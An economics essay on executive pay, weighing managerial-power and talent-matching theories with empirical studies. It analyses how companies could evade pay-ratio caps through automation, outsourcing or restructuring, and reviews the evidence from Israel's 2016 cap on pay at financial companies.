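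George Akerlof and Janet Yellen's fair-wage theory, published in 1990, is about how pay affects the rest of the workforce. It holds that workers reduce their effort in proportion when they are paid less than they consider fair, which depends partly on what others in the company earn. Someone who considers $50,000 fair but earns $40,000 would give 80% of full effort. Paying more than the fair wage would bring no extra effort.

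Akerlof and Yellen had pay gaps between groups of workers in mind, and a cashier's idea of a fair wage may not depend on the chief executive's pay. If it does, even a small drop in effort would be expensive. At a company where 100,000 employees each produce $80,000 a year, a 1% drop would cost $80 million, nearly three times the average pay of a large company's chief executive. Studies of how employees react to published pay ratios test the effect of executive pay more directly.

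### Pay for luck

An oil company's profit rises when the world oil price does, whatever its chief executive does. If boards paid for performance, they would try to exclude such gains. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) isolated changes in performance that executives could not control and found that a dollar gained through luck raised pay as much as any other dollar. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman later found the same pattern in the oil and gas industry, which had changed greatly by then. They report in *As Luck Would Have It*, a summary published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a 10% rise in oil prices increases executives' pay by 2%.

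Boards could easily filter out much of this luck, for instance by tying an option's exercise price to an index of the company's competitors. Bebchuk and Fried report that only about 5% of the 250 largest US companies used any such design in 2001.

Supporters of talent matching reply that a market would pay executives for luck. When oil prices rise, every oil company is worth more, so good decisions are worth more and companies bid more for people who can make them. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* provides some support, finding that pay for luck is stronger in industries where chief executives can move easily between companies, as one would expect if boards are matching outside offers. But it finds no evidence that these talent pools explain the overall rise in pay.

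According to Bebchuk and Fried, Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that chief executives receive more pay for luck at companies where no outside shareholder owns at least 5%. The market explanation doesn't easily explain this difference, because a higher oil price raises the value of an executive's decisions equally whether or not a large shareholder is watching. The extra pay therefore looks like rent. I think pay for luck is the best evidence for managerial power, but it shows that some pay is rent without showing how much.

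### Share prices after a sudden death

When a chief executive dies unexpectedly, the change in share price reflects what investors think the company has lost. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, studied 149 sudden deaths of top executives between 1991 and 2008, 81 of them chief executives. Prices fell further when the executive had earned more than the likely replacement would, so boards seem to pay more for people whom investors value more. Nguyen and Nielsen estimate that chief executives keep about 65% of the extra value they bring. If a chief executive adds $10 million more than a replacement would, about $6.5 million of it goes to the executive in higher pay and the rest goes to shareholders.

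Nguyen and Nielsen put the corresponding share at only 2% in Gabaix and Landier's model and about 20% in Terviö's. So executives seem to capture much more than these matching models imply, but less than the 100% or more one would expect if they set their own pay.

Share prices rose after 42% of the deaths, and Nguyen and Nielsen conclude that those executives received more than they contributed. This overstates the case, because close to half of all shares rise on an ordinary day. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) deal with this problem by measuring how much more than usual prices moved after 152 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1980 and 2012. The average change over four days was only −1%, but prices moved 3.6 percentage points more than usual in one direction or the other. They fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

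Investors also seem to have judged correctly. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Share prices typically fell when young chief executives died and rose when old ones did, especially founders, which suggests that some founders stay too long because nobody can remove them.

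A 13% loss is about 800 times the 0.016% in Gabaix and Landier's calculation. This is partly because they compare the market's expectations of ability among the very largest companies, while many of the deaths were at small ones. Share prices fell by 6.7% on average in the smallest third of companies and rose by 1.6% in the largest third, where a pay-ratio cap would restrict pay most. The results also suggest that a manager can be worth a great deal to one company and little to another. Rivals will not bid for ability that is useful only where the manager already works, so the company can keep the manager while paying much less than they contribute.

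Share price reactions to chief executives' deaths cannot show whether chief executives as a group earn too much, because they reflect the difference between the person who died and a successor. If every company overpays by $10 million, the successor will be overpaid too, and the overpayment will not move the price. Jenter and colleagues also find that changes in pay explain little of the price reactions, because pay is small relative to the value of most companies. The deaths are therefore better evidence of whether boards choose the right people than of whether they overpay them.

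Craig Crossland and colleagues studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives and found that share prices moved markedly more in recent decades than in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Carrier Management's *How have shareholders' perceptions of significance of chief executive officers changed* (2016). That fits the view that pay rose because chief executives came to matter more, or at least because investors came to believe they did.

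### When companies grew and pay did not

The talent-matching explanation fits the decades before 1970 worst. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, even though large companies grew. In their data, pay relative to company value fell by about 60% between 1936 and the 1950s and 1960s, and had only partly recovered by 2000. Gabaix and Landier call this an unsolved puzzle. They suggest that more people may have acquired the skills to run a company, that unions and social norms may have held pay down, or that companies promoted their own managers instead of competing to hire them from other companies.

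The economics blog post *Update on CEO pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) favours social norms as the explanation for executive pay in that period, which it describes as far below what executives contributed. High top tax rates may also have given executives less reason to bargain for higher pay. The norms explanation offers some support for a cap, because it implies that large American companies did well for more than 30 years while paying executives far below the market level. But these companies faced less foreign competition for much of that time, so their success is weak evidence that a cap would be harmless today.

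Data from after 2003 allowed a new test of the theory. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that between 2007 and 2009 the value of large companies fell by 17% and CEO pay by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. They point out that the managerial power theory is hard to test in the same way because it does not predict how much pay should change. It also predicts a fall in pay during a recession if outrage over pay grows.

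Executive pay has not kept up with company size since 2011. The Economic Policy Institute's ratio of CEO to worker pay, based on pay granted, was almost the same in 2024 as in 2012. The S&P 500 index roughly tripled after inflation over those years. If CEO pay had grown in proportion, the ratio would have more than doubled. A few technology giants account for a good part of the index's rise, but the typical large company also grew much faster than the pay ratio did. One possible explanation is that US shareholders have voted on executive pay since 2011, which would give boards more reason to avoid outrage over it. The close link between pay and company size from 1980 to 2011 now looks more like a feature of that period than a general law.

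### Choosing the multiple

None of these theories shows where to set a cap. If pay is mostly rent, the right limit is the least that a good chief executive would accept, which nobody can observe. If the talent-matching theory is right, pay should rise with the size of the company, so no single multiple of workers' wages suits companies of different sizes.

The best-known limit, about 20 to 1, came from experience instead. Peter Drucker, who wrote about management and advised large companies, recommended it from the 1980s onward because he thought wider gaps bred resentment and damaged morale. This is the fair-wage argument, but Drucker had no measurements showing that morale falls at 20 rather than at 10 or 50. His limit is also close to the American ratio in 1965, so it may have seemed reasonable partly because it was familiar.

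Venkatasubramanian (2009), in *What is Fair Pay for Executives?*, calls a proposed cap of 25 times the minimum wage arbitrary and tries to derive a fair ratio from information theory. Venkatasubramanian assumes that the value people place on pay grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling counts equally, and then finds the pay distribution that requires the fewest other assumptions, given the average and spread of those values. This is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of salaries form a bell curve. The curve fits the actual incomes of the bottom 90% to 95% of people well, and Venkatasubramanian extends it to the top to calculate what a chief executive should earn. In a company of 64,000 people, that is the salary only one person in 64,000 would exceed.

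No company's full salary data were available, so Venkatasubramanian assumed plausible values for the lowest and average salaries. The fair ratios, averaged over 35 large companies, are multiples of the lowest salary:

| Average salary | Fair ratio if the lowest salary is $13,100 | Fair ratio if the lowest salary is $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| $60,000 | 38.6 | 8.2 |
| $80,000 | 77.1 | 16.3 |
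| $100,000 | 131.9 | 27.9 |

Venkatasubramanian considers a ratio of 8.2 close to realistic and concludes that the 35 chief executives, who received on average 1,057 times the lowest salary, were overpaid by a factor of about 129. But a range from 3 to 132 could justify almost any cap campaigners have proposed. The method also treats the lognormal curve as fair and the top earners' departure from it as unfair, but the departure might only mean that the curve does not describe top pay.

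The results also imply that a company could justify more than doubling its chief executive's pay by cutting its lowest wage almost in half, which is odd for a measure meant to help the lowest-paid. With an average salary of $60,000, the chief executive's fair pay is about $205,000 if the lowest salary is $25,000, and about $506,000 if it is $13,100.

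## How a company responds when pay is tied to the average wage

Whatever multiple a legislature chose, a pay-ratio cap would put the same kind of constraint on every company:

*E ≤ k × W*

Here *E* is the top executive's annual pay, *W* is the average pay of the company's workers, and *k* is the multiple the law allows. A company over the limit can cut the executive's pay, raise wages, change who counts as a worker, change the form of the executive's pay, or move out of the law's reach. Campaigners hope for the first two, but a company will tend to choose whichever option costs it least.

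### What it costs to raise the average

If a company has 10,000 workers who earn $60,000 on average and a chief executive who earns $20 million, a *k* of 100 would cap the executive's pay at $6 million. Cutting the executive's pay to the cap would save $14 million a year, enough to give every worker $1,400 if the board chose to. To keep paying the executive $20 million, the company would have to raise the average wage to $200,000. That raise of $140,000 per worker would add $1.4 billion a year to the wage bill, compared with the $14 million the executive would lose under the cap.

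Each extra dollar of executive pay costs the company the same in wages whether the raise is small or large. Under a cap of 100 to 1, it requires one more cent for every worker, or $100 at a company with 10,000 workers. In general, a company with *N* workers and a cap of *k* to 1 has to spend *N/k* dollars on wages for each extra dollar at the top. At Walmart, which has 2.1 million employees, that would be $21,000 under the same 100 to 1 cap. Boards do spend shareholders' money to protect executive pay, but on a much smaller scale. American companies cannot deduct pay above $1 million for certain top executives from their taxable profit. Gardner (2025), in *Excessive CEO Pay Makes Inequality Worse*, reports that this rule cost Palantir $33 million in 2024, which the company seems to have paid instead of reducing executive pay.

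Raising the average wage to lift the pay limit costs less in a small company. Under a 100-to-1 cap, an investment firm with 50 employees who average $200,000 could pay its founder up to $20 million. To pay $22 million, it would have to raise the average to $220,000, which would cost $1 million, half of the founder's $2 million raise. But few companies of that size pay anyone 100 times the average. Under a stricter 10-to-1 cap, the firm would have to spend $5 on wages for each extra dollar it paid the founder.

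The link could also matter at a company just over the limit. If the chief executive in the first example earned $6.15 million, the average wage would have to rise by 2.5% to comply, which many companies would grant within a year anyway. After that, the limit on the executive's pay would grow only as fast as the average wage, so the executive would have a personal stake in the company's pay settlements.

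A hired executive doesn't bear most of the cost of those settlements. Agreeing to a 4% raise instead of 2% would cost this company $12 million a year and lift the cap by $120,000. Before tax, an executive who owned less than 1% of the shares would gain more in pay than they lost as their share of the profit. Many chief executives of large companies own less than that, so a cap might lead some of them to agree to larger raises. This is probably the most realistic way for a cap to raise wages in a big company, although a board that noticed would have good reason to object.

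### When the manager owns the company

Owner-managers have a stronger reason to respond if the law limits everything they take out of the company, including profit. *Macroeconomic Implications of Executive Pay Caps* (Caselli, 2025) models an economy of such managers, who differ in ability and keep whatever is left after paying their workers. A company's output is *z × l^0.75*, where *z* is the manager's ability and *l* the number of workers, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before.

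Under a cap, money above the limit is useless to the manager, who does better by paying it to the workers and so raising the limit. Output then divides into one share for each worker and *k* shares for the manager:

*manager's pay = k × z × l^0.75 / (k + l)*

The manager chooses the workforce that makes this as large as possible, which turns out to be three times *k*, whatever the manager's ability. At 50 to 1, every manager whom the cap restricts employs 150 people. Scaling the model to a company with 10,000 workers on $60,000 gives these results:

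| | Workers | Output | Wage | Manager's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 | $800 million | $60,000 | $200 million |
| Cap of 50, same workforce | 10,000 | $800 million | $79,600 | $4.0 million |
| Cap of 50, workforce that suits the manager | 150 | $34.3 million | $171,400 | $8.6 million |

Once the cap applies, the manager can more than double their pay by shrinking the company from 10,000 people to 150. Those 150 earn nearly three times their old wage. The other 9,850 have to find work at companies with less able managers, and their arrival lowers wages at those companies.

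Caselli finds that a cap of 50 lowers GDP by 12%. The top 1%'s share of income falls from 20% to 14%, but the poorer half still gets 39% of a smaller total. Expected income falls by 9% for people in the bottom nine-tenths of managerial ability. It rises by 35% at the 95th percentile, where people run companies too small for the cap to affect and can hire at the lower wages that result.

These losses occur only if nobody else has a use for the money above the limit. If the company in the table had outside shareholders, they could keep employing all 10,000 workers at $60,000 each, pay the manager the $3 million the cap allows, and take the remaining $197 million themselves, without reducing output or raising wages. Caselli suggests the model can also describe hired managers, but it then has to leave out shareholders' influence on how many people the company employs.

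The model also makes top pay much too high. A manager gets a quarter of output, so one with 10,000 workers earns 3,333 times a worker's wage. One with Walmart's workforce would earn 700,000 times a worker's wage, while Walmart's actual ratio is 958. This helps explain why even a cap of 1,000 lowers GDP in the model by 7%. Such a cap would restrict few real companies. Among the 100 S&P 500 companies with the lowest median worker pay, the Institute for Policy Studies counts only 17 with ratios of 1,000 or more. The 12% loss is therefore a poor forecast for an economy of large listed companies.

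Caselli accepts that the model is biased against caps, because the modelled economy is perfectly efficient without one. Real employers may have the power to hold wages down, managers may enlarge their companies for prestige, and workers may put in more effort when pay gaps are narrower. Some executive pay is also rent. Adding such frictions may make pay-ratio policies more attractive, according to the announcement of Caselli's April 2026 lecture, *Macroeconomic Implications of Executive Pay Caps* (Caselli, 2026).

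### Models of hired executives

Where shareholders hire the executive, the main questions are who gains from lower pay and how incentives change. Llense studies a pay limit with a French version of the talent-matching model, in which a company four times as large pays its chief executive twice as much. A limit on every company lets each one pay less without losing its executive to a rival. The model can therefore explain why representatives of French shareholders had called for a limit, provided the limit is above certain thresholds.

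*Restricting CEO Pay* fits a model of pay contracts to actual pay packages and calculates how companies would have written those contracts under various limits. Companies can easily get around a limit on one component of pay, especially cash, by paying more in another form. A limit on total pay is harder to avoid, but it makes companies less willing to pay for talent and effort. Some restrictions also lead companies to reward executives more for mediocre performance.

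Suppose an executive receives $2 million in an ordinary year and $40 million in an exceptional one, and one year in ten is exceptional. Expected pay is $5.8 million a year. Under a $6 million cap, a company that wants to offer the same expected pay has to pay almost $5.8 million in ordinary years, so the executive earns hardly anything extra for exceptional results. The Cato Institute's *Workers Won’t Benefit if Politicians Give in to Crude Populism* similarly objects that companies that want to avoid spikes in their ratio will link pay less closely to performance. However, executives now earn so much from luck that some of the link a cap would remove is not worth keeping.

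### How automation loosens the cap

Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 workers in the first example earn $35,000 and the other 4,000 earn $97,500, so the average is still $60,000. If machines replace the entire lower-paid group, the average rises to $97,500 and the cap rises from $6 million to $9.75 million, even though nobody has had a raise.

A cap tied to the median starts lower, because the median worker belongs to the $35,000 group, but it can rise more suddenly:

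| Workers replaced | Average wage | Cap on the average | Median wage | Cap on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $6.0 million | $35,000 | $3.5 million |
| 2,001 lower-paid | $66,300 | $6.6 million | $97,500 | $9.75 million |
| All 6,000 lower-paid | $97,500 | $9.75 million | $97,500 | $9.75 million |
| All 4,000 higher-paid | $35,000 | $3.5 million | $35,000 | $3.5 million |

Replacing 2,000 lower-paid workers leaves the two groups equal in size. Replacing one more moves the median into the higher-paid group. Pay in a real company is spread more evenly, so the median would rise in smaller steps.

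A cap tied to the median also gives a company an odd reason to raise wages. Instead of replacing anyone, this company could raise 1,001 of its 6,000 lower-paid workers to $97,500 and give the other 4,999 no raise. That would cost about $63 million a year and lift the cap by $6.25 million. Under a cap tied to the average, the same increase would cost ten times as much.

The cap would rarely be the reason for automating. Replacing the 6,000 workers saves $210 million a year in wages, less the cost of the machines, while the executive's limit rises by $3.75 million. But the cap would allow executives to collect more as their companies replace low-paid workers, which is what reformers worried about automation want to prevent. If an executive wants a higher limit, the company can raise it profitably by replacing workers, whereas raising wages costs the company $100 for each dollar added to the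 limit. Caselli also expects managers under a cap would probably use less labour and more capital.

The last row of the table matters for AI, which may replace well-paid programmers and analysts before it replaces cleaners. In that case, a pay cap tied to the average wage would fall as the company automated, giving the executive a personal reason to keep the well-paid jobs. A cap tied to the median wage would not change in this example.

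### Contracting out and other ways to change the count

Contracting out low-paid work affects the ratio in the same way as automating it. If the company transferred its 6,000 lower-paid workers to a cleaning or catering contractor, the average wage of its own employees would rise to $97,500, even if the transferred workers did the same jobs in the same building.

Workers whose jobs are outsourced often earn less. In a 2010 study of American workers, Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan found that janitors employed by contractors earned 4% to 7% less than similar janitors whom companies employed directly, and security guards earned 8% to 24% less. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found in 2017 that outsourcing jobs such as cleaning, catering and security in Germany lowered wages by roughly 10% to 15%. These companies were not trying to satisfy a pay cap, but under a cap, outsourcing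 that lowered a $35,000 worker's pay by $3,500 a year could also raise the limit on the chief executive's pay.

DoorDash, the food-delivery company, treats its couriers as independent contractors, so they do not count in its pay ratio. The Institute for Policy Studies puts that ratio at 12 to 1 for 2025, based on pay of $0.4 million for the chief executive and $36,373 for the median employee. DoorDash would already comply with a 20-to-1 cap, although its chief executive, Tony Xu, has a fortune of about $1.8 billion from the company.

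A company could also split itself in two. If the company in the example moved its chief executive and 200 head-office staff who average $200,000 into a separate management company, the new company could pay the executive $20 million at a ratio of 100 to 1. To prevent this, a law would have to treat all the companies in a group as one. Legislators would also have to decide whether to cover private and foreign companies. If the law excluded them, some companies would go private or move their headquarters abroad.

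Part-time work lowers a company's median pay even if hourly pay stays the same. The Institute for Policy Studies thinks a growing share of part-timers probably explains the steep fall in median pay at Ulta Beauty, a cosmetics chain. A company under a cap would have an incentive to merge two half-time jobs into one full-time job. Some workers would welcome the extra hours, but others would lose their jobs.

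The Cato Institute warns that companies might also convert benefits into salary. If our company replaced health insurance worth $10,000 per worker with the same amount in wages, a law that counted only wages would let the executive earn another $1 million. The workers would have to buy their own insurance, probably at a higher price.

A company could also use timing to get around the limit. Kashyap (2017), in *Solving Society's Big Ills, A Small Step*, proposes capping the ratio between the highest and lowest pay in an organisation, with a limit that tightens as the organisation ages, partly to encourage new organisations. Kashyap concedes that a company could use temporary staff, or hold back profits until it had reduced its workforce. Averaging the ratio over several years would make this harder.

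### Whom a cap would bind

The companies that profit most from automation are not generally the ones with the widest ratios. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, gives its own ratio as 129 to 1 in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The coffee chain Starbucks (2026) reports 1,794 to 1, although its chief executive earned less than Nvidia's. The other figures in this table come from the Institute for Policy Studies:

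| Company | Chief executive's pay | Median employee's pay | Ratio | Chief executive's limit at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | $0.4 million | $36,373 | 12 | $3.6 million |
| Amazon | $2.1 million | $40,206 | 51 | $4.0 million |
| Nvidia | $36.3 million | $282,050 | 129 | $28.2 million |
| Costco | $13.9 million | $49,186 | 283 | $4.9 million |
| IBM | $38.0 million | $49,630 | 765 | $5.0 million |
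| McDonald's | $20.6 million | $19,020 | 1,082 | $1.9 million |
| Ross Stores | $17.4 million | $10,059 | 1,730 | $1.0 million |
| Starbucks | $31.0 million | $17,279 | 1,794 | $1.7 million |
| Lumentum | $27.7 million | $9,595 | 2,884 | $1.0 million |

Under a 100-to-1 cap, Nvidia would have to cut its chief executive's pay by 22% and Starbucks by 94%. Even under a 50-to-1 cap, Nvidia could pay its chief executive $14.1 million, more than eight times what Starbucks could pay at 100 to 1.

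Nvidia's pay ratio is low partly because it pays other companies to manufacture the chips it designs, so its median pay excludes most of the factory workers behind its products. Lumentum, which also supplies AI data centres, has about 10,500 employees making its products in China, Thailand and other countries. Its median pay fell by 63% between 2019 and 2025, which the Institute for Policy Studies attributes to a growing share of hourly factory workers. Both companies have benefited from the AI boom, yet a 100-to-1 cap would allow Nvidia's chief executive to earn almost 30 times as much as Lumentum's.

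Restaurant chains differ in a similar way. Starbucks has about 367,000 employees and runs more than 21,000 stores itself, and its median employee is a part-time barista in the United States. It warns that its ratio is hard to compare with those of chains that franchise their stores, because staff in a franchised store work for the franchisee. Domino's, which franchises nearly all its American stores, has a ratio of 291. A chain that franchises can still have a wide ratio. McDonald's franchises most of its restaurants, but the ones it runs itself employ so many people that its median employee earns only $19,020.

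A company's pay ratio for a single year can be misleading. Starbucks's ratio was 6,666 to 1 in 2024, according to Gardner, when it hired Brian Niccol as chief executive with a $95.8 million package, and about a quarter of that a year later. Amazon's ratio of 51 to 1 is low because its chief executive, Andrew Jassy, received a very large share award in an earlier year. He now holds shares worth $634 million. At Nvidia, shares worth $141.3 million vested for chief executive Jensen Huang during the year, 501 times the median employee's reported pay. A law that counted shares when they vest would restrict Nvidia more tightly, although its median employee's pay would probably be higher on that measure too.

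Averages for whole industries are even less reliable. Common Dreams reports AFL-CIO figures showing that manufacturing had the widest pay gap of any sector in 2025, with average executive pay of more than $696 million, but Musk's award inflates that average too. Arts, entertainment and recreation had the next widest gap, with average executive pay of more than $24 million and median worker pay of $24,850.

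A pay-ratio cap of 100 would bind almost half of American public companies. Their median ratio was 99, up from 84 in 2022, according to Fortune (2026). If that trend continued, a fixed cap would bind more companies each year.

### Repairing the benchmark

A law could count contractors' workers as the company's own. In the example, the 6,000 outsourced workers would return to the calculation, and the average would go back to $60,000, or lower if the contractor had cut their pay. Security guards who work full-time in one company's building are easy to assign. A cleaner who covers ten offices a week is harder to assign, but the law could divide the cleaner's hours among the clients. Supply chains have no obvious boundary. If Nvidia has to count the people who make its chips, it is unclear why it should leave out the people who make the machines for the chip factories. Counting contractors also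 would not address automation, because machines have no wages to include in the average.

The cap could instead be a multiple of a national wage. The median American worker earned about $63,000 in 2025, so a 100-to-1 cap would limit every chief executive's pay to $6.3 million. Starbucks could pay almost four times as much as under a company-based cap, and Nvidia less than a quarter as much. A company could no longer raise its limit by dismissing workers or outsourcing their jobs. Its executives would also lose any personal incentive to raise wages, but that incentive is already weak in large companies. The limit would be the same for companies of every size, which is a serious drawback if the talent-matching theory is right.

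Even a national median wage can rise because people lose their jobs. If machines replaced the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and they found no other work, the median among those still employed would rise, and so would every executive's pay limit. Tying the cap to the minimum wage would prevent this. So would including people without work in the calculation, which would make the limit fall as they lost their jobs.

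Under a proposed Salary Cap Act, described in *A Fresh Approach to Limiting CEO Pay*, the US secretary of labor would set a yearly limit for each of 23 broad occupational groups, at 1.8 times the group's 90th-percentile pay. The multiple comes from the president's salary, which is 1.8 times the 90th percentile of chief executives' salaries, so the limit for executives would be near the president's $400,000. No single company could change these limits much, but wages at the bottom would have no effect on them, because they depend on what well-paid people in the same occupation earn.

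The law could instead fix each company's mix of jobs in a base year, much as a price index fixes a basket of goods, and update only the wages, so the cap would rise only if wages did. The company in the example would keep a weight of 60% on its lower-paid jobs and 40% on its higher-paid ones. Replacing or outsourcing the lower-paid workers would leave the cap at $6 million, and the law would use the market wage for any job that no longer existed at the company. A 10% raise would lift the cap to $6.21 million if it went to the lower-paid group and to $6.39 million if it went to the higher-paid group.

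The fixed job mix deals with automation inside a company more directly than the other repairs, but it becomes harder to apply over time. Companies merge, sell divisions and create jobs that did not exist in the base year. New companies are a bigger problem because they have no earlier workforce to measure. An AI company that starts with 200 engineers would have a high limit from its first day, while an older competitor's limit would still reflect the low-paid jobs it had automated. Regulators could assign each new company the typical job mix of its industry, but they would then have to decide whether a company that sells automated customer service belongs with software developers or call centres.

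## Pay caps that governments have enacted or put to a vote

In 2016, Israel capped executive pay at banks and insurers at 35 times the pay of the lowest-paid worker, including contractors' staff. Apart from the US wartime salary limit, this cap appears to be the only binding limit a government has put on total executive pay at private companies that had not asked for a rescue. Other governments have capped pay at companies they owned or had bailed out, or have limited bonuses alone.

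| Place and year | Companies covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2008 | Banks that took state aid | €500,000 a year |
| United States, 2009 | Companies rescued in the financial crisis | Set case by case at the seven largest, usually with cash salaries of $500,000 or less |
| China, 2009 | Companies owned by the central government | Basic salary of 5 to 7.5 times those companies' average wage |
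| France, 2012 | State-controlled companies | €450,000 a year, about 20 times the lowest pay |
| European Union, 2014 | Banks | Bonus no larger than salary, or twice salary if shareholders agree |
| Israel, 2016 | Banks, insurers and asset managers | Total pay of 35 times that of the lowest-paid worker |

### How Israel's law works

The bill that reached the finance committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on March 16, 2016 would only have stopped financial companies from deducting pay above 3.5 million shekels (NIS) from their taxable profit. At that meeting the committee unanimously added a hard cap on pay, which came as a surprise, according to Abudy, Amiram and colleagues (2020) in *Do Executive Compensation Contracts Maximize Firm Value?* The full Knesset passed the law 56 to 0 later that month.

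Boards may not approve pay above the limit, which covers everything an executive receives from companies in the same group except severance and pension contributions. Pay that is within the limit but above NIS 2.5 million must be approved by the pay committee, the board, most of the independent directors and the shareholders, and the company cannot deduct the part above NIS 2.5 million from its taxable income. Credit-card issuers, hedge funds, private equity funds and foreign subsidiaries are exempt.

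The law sets the limit on executive pay as a multiple of a bank's lowest pay, not its average, so a bank can't raise the limit by replacing most of its cleaners with machines. The limit rises only if the lowest-paid workers get a raise or the last of them leaves. In 2016 a minimum-wage worker cost about NIS 72,000 a year, which put the limit at NIS 2.5 million, or $660,000. The Times of Israel's *Knesset ups tax penalties for extravagant pay to bank CEOs* gave a limit of NIS 1.95 million, based on the monthly wage of NIS 4,650 alone. Using the full cost of the worker instead of the wage raised the limit for each executive by more than half a million shekels a year.

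### What happened to pay in Israel

The highest-paid executives at the covered companies had earned NIS 4.8 million on average, so the law cut many of their salaries by nearly half. Bank Leumi, one of the two largest banks, set its chief executive's and chairman's pay at NIS 2.5 million each, with no bonuses, and linked it to the bank's lowest salary, according to the business newspaper Globes. Bank Hapoalim also paid its chief executive the NIS 2.5 million maximum, according to Globes' *Top Hapoalim execs' salaries halved*.

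The Bank of Israel study *Effectiveness of Executive Compensation Cap Law* (Graham Rozen, 2024) uses pay data for the five best-paid people at 36 financial companies from 2013 to 2019. Bank chief executives and chairmen earned between NIS 1.6 million and NIS 10 million in 2016, and between NIS 1.6 million and NIS 3.3 million in 2017. Average pay fell by 27% after the law among all executives whose pay the cap restricted, and rose by 5% among the others. Pay in the restricted group had already fallen by 20% in the three years before the law, so the cap may not explain the whole decline.

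Companies mostly cut the part of pay that depended on results. Fixed pay made up 62% of the restricted executives' total in 2013, 77% in 2016 and 83% in 2019. Chief executives' pay fell by 11% while their deputies' rose by 7%, which narrowed the gap between them. By 2025 Hapoalim's chief executive cost the bank NIS 4.4 million and its chief internal auditor NIS 4 million, according to Ynet's *Bank Hapoalim posts record 9.8B-shekel profit, up 30%*. If managers compete for promotion, as tournament theory supposes, a pay gap of NIS 400,000 gives them much less to compete for than before.

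The ceiling at banks has since risen to about NIS 3.5 million, according to Calcalist's *Leumi CEO attacks executive pay law as "bad and harmful"* (2026). At a ratio of 35 to 1, that implies the lowest-paid worker costs NIS 100,000 a year. A cap tied to the lowest pay is fairly cheap to raise, because only the lowest-paid workers need a raise. At a bank with 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 earn the minimum, giving each of those 1,000 a raise of NIS 1,000 costs NIS 1 million and lifts every executive's limit by NIS 35,000. If the cap were 35 times the average wage, lifting the limit by the same amount would cost NIS 10 million.

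It is unclear whether banks raised low wages for this reason. Stein's *Salary cap hampers search for bank CEOs* already gave the figure of NIS 3.5 million in 2019, when the minimum wage was only 14% higher than in 2016, so the lowest-paid may have gained more than the minimum-wage law required. But banks may also have started below their true limit, since extra pay stopped being deductible at NIS 2.5 million. Graham Rozen suggests that companies raised low wages to protect executive pay, but does not measure it.

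### Share prices and performance

In the three days around the committee's vote, shares in the 20 covered companies rose 1.8% more than the market's movement would predict. Abudy and colleagues found a gain of 2.05% at companies that already paid somebody more than NIS 2.5 million. The gain at the other covered companies was 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Shares in eight financial companies outside the law also showed no clear change. Share prices should have fallen if executives had been worth their pay, because banks that could no longer match outside offers would lose their best managers.

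The companies' value rose by roughly the present value of the pay they would save. Investors apparently expected lower-paid executives to run the banks about as well as before.

A limit on all banks also stops them bidding against one another for executives, as in Llense's model, so the gains do not prove that the executives had been overpaid. Abudy and colleagues reply that the gains were larger at companies with fewer independent directors or directors who sat on many boards, and smaller where executives received shares. Weak boards would explain this pattern better than an end to bidding among banks. But the study covers only 20 companies and one event, so each comparison is between two groups of about ten companies.

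The results for later years are harder to interpret. Graham Rozen compares 17 companies where the cap reduced pay with 19 other financial companies, and finds no decline in share-price performance and no change in risk-taking through 2019. Share prices at the 17 companies improved relative to those of financial companies that the law didn't cover. But they also improved at covered companies that had always paid less than NIS 2.5 million, which the cap barely affected, so something else may have raised bank and insurer share prices in those years. Return on equity, which is profit divided by the shareholders' stake, fell at the companies that had to cut pay, except those that kept the same chief executive.

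### Did executives leave?

The two research teams disagree about whether more executives left after the law. Abudy and colleagues counted 84 executive departures before the law and 35 in an equally long period after it. In a later summary, *The Effects of the Law Limiting Executive Compensation in Financial Companies*, they report no increase over three years. Graham Rozen finds that departures among the five best-paid people at the restricted companies rose from 15 in the 39 months before the law to 27 in the 39 months after it.

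Much of the disagreement comes from whom each study counted. Abudy and colleagues included every departure that the covered companies announced, while Graham Rozen looked at companies where the cap reduced pay and counted only people who resigned. The second approach is better suited to detecting an effect on people whose pay fell, but Graham Rozen found only 12 extra departures, and the timing of some of them has another explanation.

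As first written, the law seemed to limit severance pay too, so executives near retirement could lose money by staying until it took effect. Globes' *Banks to provide NIS 200m for exec pay law gaffe* gives this as the main reason Hapoalim's chief executive, Zion Kenan, and a deputy chief executive of Leumi stepped down. The banks' association later challenged the law in court. The judges upheld it but protected pay rights that executives had already earned and delayed the cap until January 2017. No chief executive or chairman at the restricted companies left that year, but six did in 2018. The Jerusalem Post describes a wave of resignations across the industry before Hapoalim and Discount Bank appointed new chief executives in 2019.

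### Companies outside the law

Pay also seems to have fallen at companies the law did not cover. *Unintended Consequences of Executive Compensation Restriction* (Graham Rozen, 2026) followed chief executives and chairmen at 350 listed companies outside the law. Those who had earned more than NIS 2.5 million were paid 9% less in 2017, 22% less in 2018 and 21% less in 2019 than they would have been if the 2016 gap between them and lower-paid executives had held.

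One explanation is that executives move between the two groups of companies. About a quarter of the people who held top jobs at covered companies between 1995 and 2018 also held one at an uncovered company at some point. Pay fell furthest in industries with the most movement. Boards also seem to have started using NIS 2.5 million as a reference point. A chief executive who earned 20% more than that received annual raises about nine percentage points smaller after the law. Earning 20% more than chief executives at similar companies reduced raises by only about four points.

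These estimates probably overstate the effect. Graham Rozen selected the high-paid group by its pay in 2014 to 2016. Some of those people had unusually good years then, so their pay would have fallen anyway. The paper's check for earlier trends compares 2013 and 2014 with 2015 and 2016. Those years overlap with the selection period, so the check cannot rule this out. By 2019, the high-paid group's average pay had also returned to about its old level, and the remaining gap reflected raises for everyone else.

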